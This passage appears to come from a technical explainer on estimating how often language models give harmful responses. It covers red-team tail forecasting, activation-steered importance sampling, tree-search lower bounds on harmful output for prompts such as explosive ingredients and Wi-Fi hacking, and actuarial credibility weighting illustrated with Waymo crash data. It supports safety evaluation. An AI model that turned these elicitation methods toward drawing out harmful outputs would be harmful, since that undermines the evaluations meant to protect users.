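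Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its tail follows the line. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts left models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version, tried on only one model, kept it usable and cut the error about threefold. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

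Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities from fewer responses. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

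They also used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast worst-query risk accurately for the other 70%. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every original request had versions in both the test set and the deployment set. The deployment set was also only a little over twice the size of the test set, so this result is little evidence of how well the method forecasts for a set a hundred times larger.

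Eshra and colleagues tested two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extending a line. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps the worst fraction, searches for variations at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth, prompts that survive three rounds represent the worst one in 1,000. They estimated how often the models would produce extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

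### Bounds that don't depend on luck

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) avoid forecasting in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by considering only how likely a model is to give a harmful response to one fixed prompt. A model writes one token at a time, so its possible responses form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. Adding up the probabilities of the branches that a judge marks as harmful would give the exact answer, but the full tree is far too large to search.

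A partial search still gives a lower bound, because the harmful branches found so far can't have a greater total probability than all the harmful branches. This bound is certain, unlike a 95% confidence interval, which misses the true value about 5% of the time. To find harmful branches quickly, the search favours branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful responses. If this resemblance is a poor guide to harm, the bound will be low but still valid. The method needs the model's token probabilities and internal activations, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

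The table compares the bounds with 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals from ordinary sampling for one of the settings tested. Both methods could generate 1,000 tokens. The number of sampled responses can be calculated from the upper limit of each interval.

| Prompt and model | Sampled responses | Sampling interval | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive ingredients, Phi-4 | about 12 | 0 to 26% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
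| Explosive ingredients, Llama 3.2 3B | about 70 | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Wi-Fi hacking tools, Llama 3.2 3B | about 38 | 0 to 9.2% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bank robbery, Llama 3.2 3B | about 34 | 0 to 10% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Sampling found no harmful responses, so its lower limit was zero every time. The search proved that harmful responses were possible, but that proof may have little practical importance. If the Phi-4 bound were the true probability, repeating the prompt a billion times a day would produce one harmful response in about 120 years.

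The search gives no upper bound, so a team still has to get one from sampling. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that a one-sided bound like this can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their own method gives both upper and lower bounds by treating every unexplored branch as possibly harmful. But to certify a harm probability below one in a million, it would have to explore branches covering all but a millionth of the total probability.

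The guarantee also depends on the judge. For three of the four prompts, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. One response counted as harmful named a common network-analysis package while warning that hacking is illegal. The bound is exact for that definition of harm, which few people would choose.

### Near misses in place of failures

Jones and colleagues' method works without observed failures, but it requires data from the tail. If the tail is perfectly straight, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. At the usual settings, estimating that mean requires (z/k)² × 1², or 1,082, scores above the threshold. If the straight part of the tail contains the top 1% of queries, the team must run about 108,000 queries to get that many.

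With only the ten highest scores, the margin of error on the slope is about 55% at best. In the invented example, that error alone widens the forecast of 1 in 2,400 to a range of about 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 290. A team may accept such a wide range for a harm it would otherwise know almost nothing about. The forecast uses near misses in place of the required failures, and it assumes that the tail stays straight and that the test includes every kind of query that matters. More queries reduce the noise and make it less likely that the test omits an important kind, but they can't show that the tail stays straight beyond the data.

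The tree search makes neither assumption, but it covers one prompt at a time. To say anything about prompts in general, a team has to sample them, and the usual sample-size requirements then apply to the number of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled adversarial contexts wrapped around a request, and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% were risky for every model and task they tried. If the true share were 42%, the full-credibility standard would require about 1,500 independently sampled contexts, however precisely the team had analysed each one.

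## Driverless cars and the use of prior estimates

Waymo's driverless taxis produced nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, according to figures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). At that rate, the fleet would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles to produce 1,082 claims, a common standard for full credibility. An insurer has to set a price long before then, so it blends the few claims it has with a prior estimate. A red team that has found few failures could do the same, using an earlier model's failure rate as the prior estimate.

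Actuaries have two main rules for choosing Z, the share of weight given to the new data. For the cars, a trial is one mile driven and a failure is a claim or a reported crash. For the red team, a trial is one prompt with one response.

### The square-root rule

The older rule extends the full-credibility standard to smaller samples. If F is the standard and n is the number of failures, then

Z = √(n/F), capped at 1.

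Waymo's 11 claims would get a weight of about 0.10.

The square root comes from limiting the noise in the blended estimate. With n expected failures, the observed rate has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√n. Multiplying the rate by Z multiplies that noise by Z. The standard allows noise of 1/√F, so the actuary sets Z/√n = 1/√F, which gives Z = √(n/F).

Venter describes the same weight, Z, as the ratio of the margin of error the actuary will tolerate to the margin the data give. With 683 claims, the 90% margin is 6.3%. If the actuary will tolerate only 5%, Z is 5/6.3, or 0.79, which is also √(683/1,082).

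The rule keeps the estimate close to a weighted average of the true rate and the prior, but not necessarily within 5% of the true rate. A bad prior therefore produces a stable but wrong estimate. The proof in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* assumes that the prior has no variance or negligible variance.

### Bühlmann's rule

The other rule chooses the Z that makes the expected squared error as small as possible. Let σ² be the variance of a single trial on a given model, and τ² the variance of the true failure rate between comparable models. If the prior is the average rate of those models, the expected squared error of the blend is

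Z²σ²/n + (1 − Z)²τ²,

where n is now the number of trials. The first term is noise in the new data, and the second is the error from treating this model as an average one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Z = n/(n + K), with K = σ²/τ².

K is the number of trials at which the new data and the prior get equal weight. When comparable models have very different rates, K is small and the new data soon outweigh the prior. Z approaches 1 as trials accumulate but never reaches it, so this rule has no full-credibility standard.

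Albert Whitney, whose injury table Mowbray had used, published a formula of this form in 1918, but he assumed particular distributions for the claims and for the differences between employers. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Bühlmann showed that the formula gives the best linear estimate for any distributions with finite variances. He left open how to estimate K from data.

### Three failures in 500 trials

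Suppose a predecessor failed 2% of the time and the new model fails 3 times in 500 trials, or 0.6%. The square-root rule gives Z = √(3/1,082), or 0.05, and an estimate of 1.93%. If the true rate were 1.93%, a team would see three or fewer failures in 500 trials only about 1.3% of the time.

For Bühlmann's rule, the team can use a beta prior, from the same family used to describe differences between prompts. With α = 4 and β = 196, its mean is 2% and K is α + β, or 200. The prior counts as much as 200 trials with four failures. Adding the new results gives 7 failures in 700 trials, an estimate of 1.0%, with Z = 500/700, or 0.71.

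Using a prior worth 200 trials means expecting the new model's rate to typically differ from 2% by about one percentage point. The table shows how the estimate changes with that expectation and with the tolerance k in the square-root rule.

| Method | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule, k = 5% | 0.05 | 1.93% |
| Square-root rule, k = 30% | 0.32 | 1.56% |
| Bühlmann, typical difference 0.1 points (K ≈ 19,600) | 0.02 | 1.97% |
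| Bühlmann, typical difference 1 point (K ≈ 200) | 0.71 | 1.00% |
| Bühlmann, typical difference 2 points (K ≈ 48) | 0.91 | 0.72% |
| Observed rate alone | 1 | 0.60% |

Bühlmann's rule therefore still requires judgement. A single earlier model supplies a prior mean but can't show how much rates vary between models. The developer needs results from several of its earlier models, tested in the same way, to estimate that variation.

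The square-root rule has another problem if n counts observed failures. A clean run then gives n = 0, so Z is 0 and the estimate stays at 2%, even after 10,000 trials. The beta prior would lower it to 0.04%. If the team instead set n to the number of failures expected at the predecessor's rate, which is 200 in 10,000 trials, Z would rise to 0.43, but the estimate would still be 1.14%.

Venter discusses a milder version of this problem. The rule pushes estimates slightly upwards because it gives a low count less weight than a high one. In his example with 1,000 expected claims, the bias is 0.1%, which an insurer can ignore.

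### Objections and a defence

Klugman, Panjer and Willmot make a more basic objection in the *Problems with the approach* section of their textbook *Loss Models*. Limited-fluctuation credibility has no underlying model that justifies blending the two figures. It also includes no guidance on choosing k and P, and in the example above, changing k from 5% to 30% moves the estimate by more than a third of a percentage point.

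They also object that the method treats the prior as accurate. An actuary should ask how much more reliable the new data are than the prior, but the square-root rule measures only how reliable the new data are. It gives the same Z whether the prior comes from a million trials on a nearly identical model or from a guess.

In a later overview of credibility theory, Venter calls this indifference to the prior "both a strength and a weakness". An actuary can apply the rule without estimating how relevant the prior is, which helps because there may be no data for such an estimate. He thinks the method suits quantities that are usually stable but occasionally change by unpredictable amounts. The old estimate then stays until there is enough evidence to change it.

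Insurers benefit from stable estimates because customers dislike prices that jump every year by chance. A developer gains much less from a stable estimate of the harm rate, especially if it hides a change in the model.

Mahler (1986) argues in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* that the choice of rule often makes little difference in practice. He found that the square-root rule and Bühlmann's rule roughly agree when the full-credibility standard is about eight times K, with K expressed as a number of claims. Their weights then differ by at most 17 percentage points, and using the square-root rule raises the expected squared error by at most 12.5%. Under Bühlmann's rule, an estimate of K that is wrong by a factor of two also raises the error by at most 12.5%.

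This defence depends on the factor of eight. In the red-team example, K is 200 trials, or four expected failures, so the matching standard is eight times that, or 32 failures. A standard of 1,082 failures matches a K of about 6,800 trials, which would make sense if the new model's rate typically differed from its predecessor's by only 0.17 percentage points. If the typical difference is one percentage point, using Z = 0.05 instead of 0.71 roughly triples the expected squared error.

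### Allowing for an uncertain prior

Baron and colleagues kept the limited-fluctuation approach but gave the prior its own margin of error. They proposed three versions. The first limits the noise from the data and the noise from the prior separately, the second requires both to stay within their limits at the same time, and the third limits the error of the blended estimate.

When the limits are set separately, the data determine the maximum for Z, as in the square-root rule, because too much weight on noisy data makes the estimate unstable. The prior determines the minimum, because the prior's weight, 1 − Z, must not be too large when the prior is uncertain. If the minimum is above the maximum, no weight is acceptable, and Baron and colleagues call this "no credibility".

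In one example, an insurer has three years of data with 360 expected claims a year. Its prior for the yearly total is 72,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and it wants to be within 5% with 95% probability. When claim sizes vary little, any Z (the weight on the data) between about 0.816 and 0.822 meets this target. When they vary more, the maximum Z falls to 0.623, which is below the minimum, so no Z works. Reducing the prior's standard deviation to 3,000 lowers the minimum to 0.39, and the insurer can again combine the data with the prior.

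The red-team example fails this test badly. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the prior has a standard deviation of one percentage point. With the usual 5% tolerance and 90% probability, the 500 trials allow a Z of at most 0.10, while the prior requires at least 0.94. No Z satisfies both limits until the tolerance reaches about 32%. If a team reported 1.93% under the ordinary square-root rule, readers could not tell from that figure that both the trials and the prior were too imprecise for a 5% margin.

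### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Jang's paper applies credibility theory to an AI system already in use. It covers 648 crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, all with Waymo's driving system engaged. The regulator doesn't collect mileage, so Jang estimated from Waymo's published totals that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that period. The overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

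The table shows the weights from the Bühlmann–Straub method, a 1970 extension of Bühlmann's rule to groups of different sizes. The last column shows the weights that the square-root rule would give with a standard of 1,082.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Bühlmann–Straub Z | Blended rate | Square-root Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 | 0.48 |
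| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 | 0.35 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 | 0.41 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 0.26 |

Phoenix has the lowest crash rate. It also has the most miles, so Bühlmann–Straub gives it the most weight. The square-root rule gives it less weight than San Francisco or Los Angeles because it had fewer crashes. A red team using the square-root rule would likewise give less weight to good results than to bad ones from the same number of trials.

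The Bühlmann–Straub weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. The weights are this low because Jang estimated the variation within each city from separate figures for each software version and quarter, and those figures varied far more than chance would explain. If he had assumed that all the variation within cities was due to chance, every weight would have been above 0.9. Some of the extra variation may come from the mileage estimates, since the public data don't give miles for each version.

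### Borrowing from similar cities

The Bühlmann–Straub method pulls every city's estimate towards the same average. Jang wanted the estimate for a new city to draw more on data from cities with similar driving conditions. He divided seven cities into 5,239 map cells and described each by its roads, junctions, land use, population and past crashes. He trained a small neural network to turn each description into 32 numbers, with similar numbers for cells where human drivers crash at similar rates. He then averaged over the cells to give each pair of cities a similarity score between 0 and 1. Boston and San Francisco scored 0.87, and Austin and Phoenix scored 0.91.

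In the full model, the logarithm of a city's crash rate includes a city effect, and similar cities have correlated effects. The forecast for a new city is therefore weighted towards the results of the cities it most resembles, and the forecast range narrows as the resemblance increases.

The resulting forecasts for new cities look much too low. The medians are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, but the lowest rate among the four deployed cities is 2.9. This is probably because the forecasting formula leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by roughly six. Including that factor would raise Boston's forecast to about 7, close to San Francisco's actual rate.

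Jang tested the approach by leaving out one city at a time, fitting each model to the other three, and scoring how much probability it gave to the missing city's crash count. Scores closer to zero are better. A model with one rate for all cities scored −133.2, mostly because it predicted Phoenix's count badly. A model in which cities differ independently scored −28.2, and the model with learned similarities scored −30.2. Models using two simpler measures of similarity scored −29.6 and −30.2.

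The losing model pooled all the cities completely, although the abstract describes it as "no pooling". The large improvement came from letting a new city differ from the average, which widens the forecast range. The learned similarities added nothing measurable, and the order of the four better models changed when Jang repeated the calculation with different random seeds.

He then simulated cities whose crash rates followed the learned similarities. With 40 crashes per city, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting the learned similarities' advantage over the simplest measure of similarity. More crashes in the same four cities would not reliably reveal it, because most of the noise came from having so few cities. Similarly, a developer who wants to know how well old models predict new ones needs more pairs of old and new models, not just more trials on one pair.

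An insurer would also need different data to set a price. The regulator's reports include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, and the crash rate is more than ten times the rate of liability claims. The model leaves out the cost of each crash.

### When a predecessor is a poor prior

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), in force since May 2014, gives American actuaries guidance on choosing a prior. Under the standard, actuaries should choose a practical procedure that suits its purpose and is expected to give reasonable results, and they should consider the characteristics of both the new data and the prior data. The standard prescribes no formula and no value for k or P, and it allows actuaries to assign full, partial or zero credibility by judgement, without a rigorous model. The summary accompanying the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Annual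 Report 2025* (2026) names seven standards that the board worked on in 2025, and No. 25 is not one of them.

The standard is firmer about which data can serve as a prior. They should resemble the new data in ways that affect the risk, such as the frequency and size of claims. If the prior data don't, and the actuary can't adjust them, the standard says they "should not be used".

A previous model's failure rate may not pass that test after new training. Jang makes the same point about cars, whose risk changes abruptly with each software release. But one version accounts for nearly all the crashes in his data, so the data can't show how large such changes are. Bühlmann had noticed the general problem in the 1960s, when nearly all actuarial work allowed risks to differ from one another but assumed that each stayed the same over time.

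Prior estimates are most dangerous when a safe model is followed by a worse one. Suppose the old model failed 0.2% of the time and the new one fails 15 times in 500 trials, or 3%. The square-root rule gives Z = 0.12 and an estimate of 0.53%. At that rate, the team should have seen two or three failures, not 15. A beta prior worth 200 trials gives 2.2%, but one worth 5,000 trials gives 0.45%, so Bühlmann's rule doesn't protect a team that is too confident in the old model. Before blending, the team should check whether the prior makes the new result very improbable. If it does, the old rate probably no longer applies.

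If the team measured the old model's 2% with last year's attacks, that figure may be a poor guide to how well either model resists this year's attacks. The team can run the new attacks on the old model, with the same judge, and use that result as the prior. This corrects for the change in the test but not for the effects of new training.

For a developer that releases versions regularly, Venter's overview includes a formula that allows for change. Let J be the variance of the change in the true rate between versions, divided by the variance of the observed rate in one test. The weight on each new test is then

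next Z = (Z + J)/(Z + J + 1),

where Z is the weight the previous test received. With 500 trials per version and rates near 2%, the weight settles at about 0.15 if the rate typically changes by 0.1 percentage points between versions, and at about 0.77 if it changes by one point. The formula assumes that every update comes from the same distribution of changes. A developer that mostly makes small updates but occasionally retrains the model would have to raise the weight after retraining, or discard the old rate altogether.
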